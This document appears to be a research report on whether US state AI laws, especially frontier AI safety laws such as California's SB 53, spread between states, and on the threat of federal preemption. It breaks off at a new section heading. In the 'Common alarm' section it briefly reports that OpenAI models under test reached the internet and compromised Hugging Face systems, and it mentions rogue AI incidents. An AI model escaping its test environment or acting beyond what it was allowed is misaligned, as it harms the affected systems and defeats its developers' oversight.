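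Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded faster than the effects of the others. Larger cities were better at learning, less worried about losing business and less likely to imitate. The two conceded that the categories overlap. For example, when a nearby city bans smoking in restaurants, other cities can learn from the ban, but their restaurants may also gain or lose customers.

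### Party has overtaken geography

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether more of its 15 nearest states had adopted it than chance would predict. Their measure runs from −1 to 1. If 16 states have adopted and 5 of them are among the nearest 15, it is 0.01, because 5 is about what chance would produce. If 10 of the 16 are among the nearest 15, it is 0.998. They built similar measures from states' demographics, presidential votes and party control.

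Geography was the best predictor of adoption until the 1990s. In the 2010s, party control was a stronger predictor than geography for states with a trifecta, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.64 compared with 0.42. For a state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, a one-point rise in the party measure raises that chance to about 9 percent, while the same rise in the geographic measure raises it to about 7 percent. Similar voting also mattered more than before, but states with divided governments did not follow other divided states.

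DellaVigna and Kim illustrated this change by simulating the spread of a California law. When they used the influences estimated for the 1990s, the law spread through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. When they used the estimates for the 2010s, it spread mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and was less likely to reach Utah and Arizona than in the 1990s simulation.

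Researchers disagree about whether a state's neighbors matter less than they used to. *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (2021), which covers 556 policies, found that the effect of bordering states declined between 1960 and 2014, while the effect of ideological similarity stayed fairly stable. DellaVigna and Kim found that the effect of geography held steady while the effect of party grew to exceed it. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the first study looks at states that share a border and the second at the 15 nearest states. Either way, politically similar states now predict a state's choices at least as well as its neighbors do.

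Two field experiments also raise doubts about the role of geography. Cruz and Pereira sent local politicians in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States information about new policies, varying which place had adopted them first. They found no reliable evidence that politicians were more interested when the early adopter was nearby. However, the experiments measured interest in learning about a policy, which may not lead a politician to vote for it.

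### When states respond to the same event

States can adopt similar laws without copying each other when they respond to a shared cause, such as a scandal, a new technology or a lobbyist who works in several capitals. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, for example, gave every legislature a reason to act on AI at the same time.

Suppose an event gives each of 20 Democratic states a 30 percent chance per year of passing a law, and each of 20 Republican states a 5 percent chance, regardless of what other states do. In the first year, about six Democratic states and one Republican state pass it. In the second year, each remaining Democratic state is still six times as likely to pass it as each remaining Republican state. The Democratic states also have six political allies that already passed the law, while the Republican states have only one. A researcher could easily conclude that states follow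 their political allies, although no state in this example influenced another.

Researchers can remove part of the problem by comparing states within the same year, which cancels out shocks that affect all states equally. They can also control for each state's politics. These steps are not enough if some states react more strongly to an event for unmeasured reasons. DellaVigna and Kim's model of diffusion does not account for whether a law leans Democratic or Republican, so states that independently favor the same law can look as if they are influencing each other. They say their results mostly describe patterns and do not prove causes.

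Researchers have found that a switch from divided government to a trifecta has recently made a state more likely to pass the kind of law its new ruling party favors. This is better evidence that party control matters, but it doesn't show that one state copied another, because a newly elected majority may be passing laws it already wanted.

### An event history of AI laws

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied event history analysis to AI, with a list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Their main model uses 266 state-years of data and 15 explanatory variables to identify what predicts a state's first AI law. One variable is whether a bordering state had adopted an AI law by the previous year.

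The coefficient for a neighbor's adoption is 0.86, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is 0.94. The coefficient implies that the estimated odds of adopting are about 2.4 times as high (e^0.86) for a state with a neighbor that has adopted, if everything else in the model is equal.

The uncertainty is large, however. The 95 percent range, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient, is −0.98 to 2.70, which converts to an odds ratio between roughly 0.4 and 15. For a state that would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of adopting in a given year, the best estimate is 21 percent, with a range of 4 to 62 percent.

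An odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, lies well within the range, as does 1.5, the ratio implied by DellaVigna and Kim's geographic coefficient. The result is compatible with neighbors discouraging adoption, making no difference or encouraging it strongly, so the ratio of 2.4 is not evidence either that neighbors matter for AI laws or that they don't.

The coefficient also changed sign, falling to −0.20 with a standard error of 0.74, when Parinandi and colleagues let states adopt more than one AI law. The estimates are uncertain mainly because there are so few laws. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable in a model like this, but 27 laws and 15 variables work out to fewer than two laws per variable.

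| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordering state has adopted | 0.86 (0.94) | 2.4 | 0.4 to 15 |
| Ideologically similar state has adopted | −1.95 (1.23) | 0.14 | 0.01 to 1.6 |
| State unemployment, per percentage point | −1.04 (0.51) | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.96 |
| National inflation, per percentage point | −2.51 (0.61) | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
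| Democratic trifecta | 2.19 (1.23) | 9 | 0.8 to 100 |

The ranges for unemployment and inflation exclude 1. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that this is because voters see AI as a destroyer of jobs and legislators avoid the subject when the economy is bad. The range for unemployment barely excludes 1, so that result is suggestive at best.

The inflation result is probably weaker, though it looks much firmer. The model uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the estimate depends on about six values. Other changes between those years, including the pandemic, could explain the result. The list of bills also stops in August 2022, during a year of high inflation, so it omits any laws that governors signed that fall. This could make inflation appear to discourage AI laws.

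Democratic control has the largest positive estimate in the table, but the estimate is too uncertain to meet the usual 95 percent standard. The association disappeared when Parinandi and colleagues looked at which states introduced AI bills rather than which enacted them. The link to party is clearer in individual votes, where liberal and Democratic legislators were more likely to support consumer protection bills. Votes on AI bills also became more partisan over the period.

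### Searching for copied text

Text reuse, the copying of wording from one bill into another, can provide evidence that adoption dates cannot, as the California misprints did. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, examined 1,804 AI bills for text reuse. It covered 1,564 state bills and 240 congressional bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025.

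Pham and colleagues compared these bills with three model bills, which are templates that groups offer to legislators. The human resources company Workday reportedly developed one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published another, the Online Civil Rights Act, in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, finished the third in August 2024.

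Pham and colleagues used a computer to split each text into sentences and score how closely they matched, based on the number of character insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. For example, two 100-character sentences would score 80 percent if this took 20 deletions and 20 insertions. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences, each at least ten words long, scored 80 percent or more against a sentence in the bill.

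The rule still matches lightly edited text, but it doesn't account for meaning. Adding "not" to a long sentence reverses a duty but barely changes the score. The rule can also miss a bill that borrows an idea in new words or copies only nine sentences.

| Model bill | Highly similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to April) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), New York (2), Massachusetts (2), Washington (1) |
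| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (1.4 percent) were highly similar to any of the three. The clearest case is the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security. Pham and colleagues suggest that news coverage and advocacy against Workday's model may partly explain why it became less common in 2025. That is possible, but the 2025 data cover less than four months.

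The 1.4 percent figure understates copying overall because it counts only copying from three chosen model bills. Colorado's 2024 law and the Connecticut bill that James Maroney sponsored that year had the same wording, which the figure would not count. The Record, a news site, had earlier linked a Connecticut bill to Workday's model bill, but the Connecticut bill fell short of the ten-sentence rule.

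Similar wording also does not show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 closely match the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, although the committee did not release it until that December. The committee may have taken wording from existing bills, or sponsors may have seen an early draft. Pham and colleagues used each bill's latest version, so legislators could also have added the wording after the release.

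*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, analyzed more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that copying across states was rare and mostly limited to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. A shared definition is weak evidence that one state's policy influenced another's, because two states can define artificial intelligence in the same words and regulate it differently, or one can regulate it while the other sets up a study committee.

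Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (August 2025), found much the same. Most of the similarity came from sponsors who reintroduced their own bills in later sessions, duplicate bills within one session, and states that described AI in similar terms. Reuse across both states and sessions was limited. Kim's collection also has more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, so the dissertation and the conference paper may well use the same data and should probably count as one finding.

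### Pairs of states and combinations of conditions

*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), a Penn State study, used a dyadic model, which analyzes pairs of states instead of single ones. Researchers can use such a model to test whether, for example, a state is more likely to adopt what a rich state has adopted than what a nearby one has. The study found that economic capacity and professional institutions drove the adoption of AI policy, and that geographic proximity did not.

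Analyzing states in pairs gives researchers many more rows of data without adding any laws. Fifty states make 2,450 ordered pairs, and when one state adopts a law it changes 98 of them, because it is the possible follower in 49 and the possible leader in another 49. Unless researchers correct for this, the results look more certain than they are. Two states that respond to the same event can also look like leader and follower. The study was also narrow, dealing mainly with security risks in state governments' own use of AI.

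Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied a different question in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They followed 386 bills up to October 2025 to find the conditions under which bills passed, failed or stalled. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's separate effect. For example, bills tended to stay active without passing in Democratic-leaning states with a Democratic governor and a strong business environment.

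Denford and colleagues considered six conditions: income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and the state's partisan leaning. None of these measures what other states had done, so the analysis could not have detected diffusion. Many of the explanations are also guesses made after the fact, which the researchers acknowledge with phrases such as "we speculate".

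Passage rates varied by subject. Of 114 bills on responsible governance, which mostly concerned how governments manage AI, 44 (38.6 percent) passed. Bills on transparency and trust passed at a rate of 15.5 percent, and bills protecting individuals passed least often. A study that counts all AI laws together will therefore include a large share of the kind that legislators find easiest to pass.

### Where the studies agree

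| Study | Data | Design | Result on spread between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | 181 bills, 2018–2022 | Event history analysis | Too uncertain to tell |
| Pham and colleagues | 1,804 bills, 2023–April 2025 | Text comparison with three model bills | At most 1.4 percent highly similar |
| Kim | Over 600 bills, 2017–2025 | Text similarity and regression | Limited copying between states |
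| *Regulating AI in State Governments* | Adoption of AI policy by states | Pairs of states | No effect of proximity |
| Denford and colleagues | 386 bills, to October 2025 | Combinations of conditions | Not tested |

None of these studies found that AI laws spread from neighbor to neighbor. Only the Penn State study reported that proximity does not matter, while Parinandi and colleagues had too few laws to tell. The text studies found little copying between states, but states can adopt each other's ideas without copying the wording.

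The studies agree more on conditions within states. Kim found that bills did better when the sponsor was aligned with both the legislature and the governor, as veto-player theory predicts. Bills with more cosponsors and bills in states with more technology jobs also did better. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI legislation. This fits the weak association that Parinandi and colleagues found between Democratic control and adoption.

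Parinandi and colleagues found that states with larger economies were somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, while Kim found that bills in such states were less likely to pass. Both can be true if larger states introduce more bills. A large state that introduces 100 bills and passes 5 has a success rate of 5 percent, while a small state that introduces 5 and passes 1 has a rate of 20 percent. The large state is still more likely to end up with at least one AI law.

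Which bills researchers include can matter as much as the method they use. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 AI bills and classed 61.7 percent as regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, such as a bill to set up a task force or order a report. Pham and colleagues likewise found that about 30 percent of their bills dealt with task forces.

A neighbor effect is harder to interpret when a study treats every AI law alike. If Alabama sets up an AI commission and Georgia later restricts deepfakes, the study would record Georgia as following its neighbor, even though the two laws do quite different things. Combining unrelated laws can also hide real diffusion, because a law that spreads quickly makes up only a small part of the total. Companion chatbot laws would be a good subject for a separate event history analysis, since they are numerous,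 fairly similar and recent enough for researchers to interview the sponsors.

### Almost no frontier bills

The list Parinandi and colleagues used ends about eighteen months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, so their results don't cover frontier AI bills. The later studies could include only a few such bills. MultiState counted a dozen AI safety bills in the 2025 sessions, which would be about 3 percent of the Brookings sample even if all of them were in it. Pham and colleagues' sample covers the months when SB 1047 was before the California legislature, but none of their three model bills is about frontier models.

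Results for AI bills in general may not carry over to frontier AI bills. Frontier AI laws mainly affect a few large developers rather than local employers, so competition between states should discourage them less than it discourages other AI laws.

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, far too few for an event history analysis. Dunne says the laws appear to be an "intentionally coordinated set". If so, the states did not decide independently. Researchers can still compare the three texts line by line and look into who drafted them, much as Walker used misprints to identify states that had copied from California.

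## Did California's frontier AI law spread to other states?

New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that take most of their wording from California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Legislators in at least seven more states considered frontier AI proposals in 2026. Of those seven states, only Connecticut enacted anything, and it adopted just one part of California's law. SB 53 clearly shaped what the other states wrote. It is harder to tell whether it also made them more likely to pass a law, because the same advocates and companies worked in several state capitals and legislators everywhere were reading the same alarming news.

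### The three laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same, except for universities' academic research | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but they must describe it "in detail" | Same as California |
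| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Incidents that put people in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No requirement | No requirement | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected |
| Statement naming the company's owners | No requirement | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
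| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |

Published comparisons do not always match the statutes. A CSIS comparison of six state bills with European, international and company frameworks gives Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days, but the Illinois text sets it at 72 hours. It also gives California's start date as January 2027, but the law took effect in January 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

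Each state's duties apply on top of the others', so the penalties add up. From 2028, a company that broke its own framework could owe $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all. For a later violation, the total could reach $7 million, or 1.4 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

### What the wording shows

All three laws define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Three legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen the same twelve words independently. The laws also list the same ten topics that a framework must cover, in the same order.

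New York's drafters copied even California's stated reasons for its law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with sixteen findings, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats ten of them with small changes. For example, the claim that California "is leading the world" in AI research becomes a claim about New York. Both laws list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, though wildfires are a more obvious concern in California. New York left out the findings that mention Newsom's working group and the one that praises whistleblower protections, which its law lacks.

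Illinois borrowed from both California and New York. In the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, the whistleblower section follows California's. So does the framework clause, which requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The 72-hour deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the ownership statement come from New York.

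Illinois also appears to have copied a drafting mistake from New York. New York's law fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without filing the ownership statement, but it never defines "large frontier model", only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The Illinois law uses the same undefined term in a nearly identical sentence. Jack Walker used similar evidence, shared misprints, to trace fair trade laws to California.

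The shared threshold of 10^26 operations is weak evidence that other states copied California, because CSIS traces it to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which any state could have used. The $500 million revenue test and the figure of 50 deaths or injuries are better evidence, because they entered the other states' texts only after California had settled on them.

### How many states tried

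| State | Proposal | Where its design came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | RAISE Act | Its own, then California's | Enacted |
| Illinois | SB 315 | California's and New York's, plus an audit | Enacted |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Whistleblower protection only | Enacted |
| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | California's | Not enacted |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | An older design with a spending test | Not enacted |
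| Utah | HB 286 | California's, plus a child protection plan | Died in the House |
| Nebraska | A frontier AI bill | Not traced here | Not enacted |
| Tennessee | A frontier AI bill | Not traced here | Not enacted |
| New Jersey | A5275 | Disclosures to the attorney general | Committee hearing, no vote |

Two of these nine states have enacted a full frontier AI law, and both laws closely match California's. Looking only at enacted laws would overstate how far California's law has spread. The number of attempts suggests that copying the text is easier than passing it. Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces California's language, including the revenue test and the 15-day deadline. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* listed Massachusetts among the states considering such legislation in December 2025, and the state still has no law.

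A count by state also leaves out bills that lost to a competing bill in the same legislature. Besides SB 315, Illinois legislators had at least four other proposals on frontier AI, including the liability shield that OpenAI backed.

Connecticut's SB 5 adopted the one major part of SB 53 that New York left out, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. It does not require developers to publish a framework or report incidents to the state. Engine describes SB 5 as a law that regulates frontier developers, but whistleblower protection is its only provision of that kind.

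New Jersey has not passed a frontier AI law, although MultiState's map of May 2026 marks it as having one. The article beside the map names Illinois as the third state, so the map is probably wrong. According to LegiScan's *NJ A5275* (2026), senators introduced a bill identical to A5275 only on 11 June. On 19 October an Assembly committee discussed A5275 and two other AI bills but took no votes (Seewald, *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs*, 2026). Three days later AEI still counted three states with frontier AI laws.

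### Shared drafters

There is good evidence that states ended up with similar bills because the same people wrote or promoted them, regardless of what California did. In July 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, the Carnegie Endowment found that pending bills in California, New York and Michigan would all make major developers publish safety protocols. It attributed their shared emphasis on transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047.

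Two pairs of bills share provisions that California's law lacks. Michigan's HB 4668 and an early Illinois bill, HB 3506, both covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and $100 million on all their models in a year, according to CSIS. In 2026 Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, introduced a bill that combined audits with a "public safety and child protection plan". The summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* closely resembles Utah's HB 286 before the Utah sponsor removed the audit. Utah and Illinois must have taken the idea of a child protection plan from somewhere other than California's law, most likely from advocates active in both states.

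CSIS reports that state lawmakers coordinated their efforts and that many of the same civil society groups, some funded by the same philanthropies, worked on several bills. It concludes that the frameworks evolved together and that no single government exported its own.

That account fits the period before September 2025 better than the period after. Michigan's bill, the first Illinois bill and the version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 all defined the companies they covered by spending. The bills that came after SB 53 mostly use its revenue test. One of them, *SB3312* in the Illinois General Assembly, had the same title as the eventual Illinois law and would have created a public computing cluster called ILCompute, evidently named after California's CalCompute. CSIS calls this pattern a possible "lock-in effect", in which a version that has already passed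 becomes the benchmark for the next bill.

Advocates may well have carried the new wording from state to state. If they dropped their earlier designs because California had enacted a different one, California's decision still changed what other states considered, which is diffusion by the usual definition. Shared drafters would be a rival explanation only if the bills would have looked the same without SB 53, and the change in their wording suggests they would not have.

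### OpenAI's campaign for matching laws

Some developers, including OpenAI, want states to copy one another. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism" because the states would set the national standard before Congress does. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states can reach a de facto national standard "by passing laws that mirror one another". He said every state law should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that requiring more risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules. He also wanted states to leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

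A month before California's legislature passed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to harmonize state rules with national and emerging global standards. By the spring of 2026, after California and New York had both enacted laws, it was supporting Illinois's SB 315. The company wrote in a Daily Herald op-ed that it had engaged with Illinois policymakers as the bill took shape.

OpenAI's interest in uniform rules could explain why Illinois's law resembles the other two, but that interest depended on California having acted first. A company that already has to comply with one state's law benefits when the next state copies it. Before September 2025 there was no such law to copy, and OpenAI lobbied in California for federal and European standards instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a liability bill that OpenAI backed, still reflected that older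 aim. A developer could have met its conditions by agreeing to European safety requirements or signing an agreement with a federal agency. Legislators instead passed the bill built on California's text.

OpenAI therefore looks more like a channel through which California's law spread than a rival explanation to diffusion. Its campaign makes it harder to know what Illinois legislators thought of the law. They may have studied California's experience, or simply accepted a text that the companies had already accepted. California's law had been in force for less than five months when they voted, so they cannot have learned much from its results.

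### Common alarm

Legislators may also have been reacting to the same events. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, and in July OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy, who sponsors New Jersey's bill, cited these and similar incidents at Anthropic when he argued for it in October, according to Seewald.

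The dates limit how much these events can explain. Macurdy introduced his bills in May, before the July incidents. New York's governor and legislators settled on their text in December 2025, before Mythos. Illinois legislators voted weeks after the Mythos announcement, so alarm plausibly influenced them. But alarm can explain at most why a state acted when it did, not why Illinois chose the same ten topics as California or repeated New York's undefined term. Most legislatures had already finished their 2026 sessions when news of the July incidents broke, so the 2027 sessions will be a better test of whether alarm alone produces laws, and whether those laws still follow California's wording.

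### What sponsors said they copied

Public statements mostly agree with the texts. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York", and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* and Dougherty say much the same. But Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* calls the law "the first of its kind in the country", which is true only of the audit. Sponsors like to claim originality, so their statements are weaker evidence than the wording of SB 315, which is enough to show where the law came from.

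### A veto threat that carried the text

California's law, SB 53, spread to New York through the governor. New York legislators had passed their own, stricter bill on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, so California's law cannot have prompted them to act. Governor Hochul demanded California's text as a condition of signing, and legislators accepted most of it because she could veto their bill.

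Studies of diffusion usually treat a state as a single actor that either adopts a policy or does not. In New York, Governor Hochul wanted to follow California but the legislature did not. A researcher who dated New York's adoption by Hochul's signature on 19 December would record the state as following California, while one who used the legislature's vote would record it as the leader.

An enacted law helps a governor in this position by providing a milder text to work from. Without SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, or bargained over the legislature's own wording and ended up with a stricter law than California's. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 made a New York law more likely, but it did make a law without a ban on risky releases more likely.

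Scott Wiener left the release ban out of SB 53, the text Hochul imported, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Neither New York's final law nor Illinois's has a release ban, so Newsom's veto probably influenced what developers may do under all three states' laws. In Illinois, legislators rather than the governor chose the wording, and Governor Pritzker signed the bill without using his power to propose changes.

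Veto players can also stop a law from spreading, as Utah's House leaders did. Their effect depends on what they want. A governor who wants a mild law may copy one from another state, while chamber leaders who want no law will let a bill modeled on California's expire without a vote.

### Do the laws get stricter as they spread?

Each new law has been stricter than the last in some way. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports, raised the penalty for repeat violations and required an ownership statement, but it dropped whistleblower protection. Illinois kept New York's additions and added an annual audit, and its law is the only one stricter than its predecessor on nearly every point.

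The record looks different when it includes the bills that failed. CSIS found that the most demanding proposals got nowhere, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Audits show this well. At least seven bills have contained an audit requirement at some stage:

- California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed
- California's SB 53, whose authors added an audit in the summer of 2025 and removed it in September
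- New York's RAISE Act, which lost its audit before the legislature voted
- Utah's HB 286, which lost its audit before its first hearing
- Didech's earlier bill in Illinois, which did not become law
- Michigan's HB 4668, which has not passed
- Illinois's SB 315, which became law

One success in seven does not show a trend toward stricter laws. But the results would make sense if legislatures can usually go only a little further than the last enacted law. Developers already had to publish frameworks in California and would soon have to in New York, so an audit of whether they follow those frameworks was a modest step. In 2024, SB 1047 had tried to introduce frameworks, audits and a release ban all at once. Lehane's list of essential elements now includes audits, so the next state to copy the Illinois law may meet less resistance from OpenAI than California did.

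Illinois's law is also stricter about when developers can follow a federal rule instead. All three states let developers satisfy some duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires independent audits, as Illinois's own law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. However, Illinois delayed its framework requirement until two years after California's took effect, so part of the stricter law is not yet in force.

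California has since taken a similar step with SB 813 and AB 1405, its September 2026 laws on AI verifiers and auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that AB 1405 covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared they would create separate audit rules for California.

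California could be following Illinois here, but there is little evidence that it is. California's new laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. In an order later that month, Newsom asked officials to consider checks by outsiders inside the labs, but LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes that order to alarm over rogue AI incidents. Shared alarm explains California's second round of rulemaking better than it explains the laws in New York and Illinois.

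### Spread through the market

A state's rules can also affect other states without their legislatures acting, if companies find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version of this the Brussels effect, and the Californian version is sometimes called the Sacramento effect. When Newsom signed SB 53, Fortune (2025) wrote that California "may effectively set the standard for AI oversight". After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the three states had in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will operate their models nationwide.

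Frontier AI suits this kind of spread because few companies build the models and each sells much the same product everywhere. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. More models have probably passed that level since, but the number of companies is still small.

Only some of SB 53's duties can spread this way. People in Nebraska can also read a framework that a company posts on its website to comply with California's law, and the company has little reason to write a second one. The law's other provisions don't have this effect outside California. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not publish them. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, and the whistleblower rules, which let employees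 sue, are part of the state's labor code.

There is little direct evidence that California's law has changed what companies do in states without a frontier AI law. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for Illinois's law to review the documents they wrote for California or New York and make sure they are up to date. But all three states have laws, so this advice suggests only that one document can serve several regulators.

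That effect is hard to isolate because the largest developers published safety frameworks before anyone required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, and CSIS notes that 20 companies had made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. A framework that people in Texas can read today might exist even without California's law.

Researchers could look instead for changes after January 2026, when California's law began requiring companies to publish and follow a framework. CSIS cites a useful baseline, the Future of Life Institute's safety index for 2025, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. If the other four began reporting such tests around the time the law took effect, the law would be a plausible cause, though pressure from customers, investors or the incidents of 2026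 could also explain the change.

Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association told legislators that companies might withhold AI products from the state rather than comply with its rules. That seems unlikely for a frontier AI law that matches California's, since developers would already be doing most of what it requires. It is more plausible when a state writes its own rules, especially for smaller companies, which were Ramirez's main concern.

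Market spread may even slow the spread of laws. If a state's residents can already read the published frameworks, its legislators gain less from passing a copy of SB 53, and they still face the opposition. They would still gain incident reports of their own, the power for their attorney general to sue, and protection for employees who work in the state. Connecticut's decision to enact whistleblower protection makes some sense in this light, because no other state's law could have supplied it.

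## How does the threat of federal preemption change what states do?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court had displaced any state's frontier AI law. The Trump administration had spent a year trying to discourage state AI laws with lawsuits, threats to funding and proposals to Congress. Fewer states passed AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although the number of laws fell much less. The pressure probably helped stop bills in some Republican states, but Illinois still passed a stricter frontier AI law than California's or New York's.

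### Who can undo a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called federal preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Judges can also find that a federal statute preempts a state law by implication, for example because a company could not obey both.

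States do not need federal approval to legislate. SB 53 took effect without it and will stay in force unless Congress preempts it, a judge blocks it or California repeals it. Even if Congress does not preempt a state law, judges can strike it down for violating the Constitution, for example by compelling companies to speak or by interfering too much with business between states.

A president cannot preempt state laws by issuing an order. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department would first have to refer a law to the Justice Department, which would have to sue, and a court would have to grant an injunction. Until then, companies must obey the state law.

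### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

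Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the renewed effort, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave officials five main tasks:

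- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- The department also had to make states on that list ineligible for certain broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
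- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. But it also required the Commerce Department's list to include laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment. Frontier AI laws consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties, so they were obvious targets for this clause and for the FCC's standard.

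Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although the White House said it would leave such laws alone.

In its legislative framework, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

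### Lawsuits and broadband money

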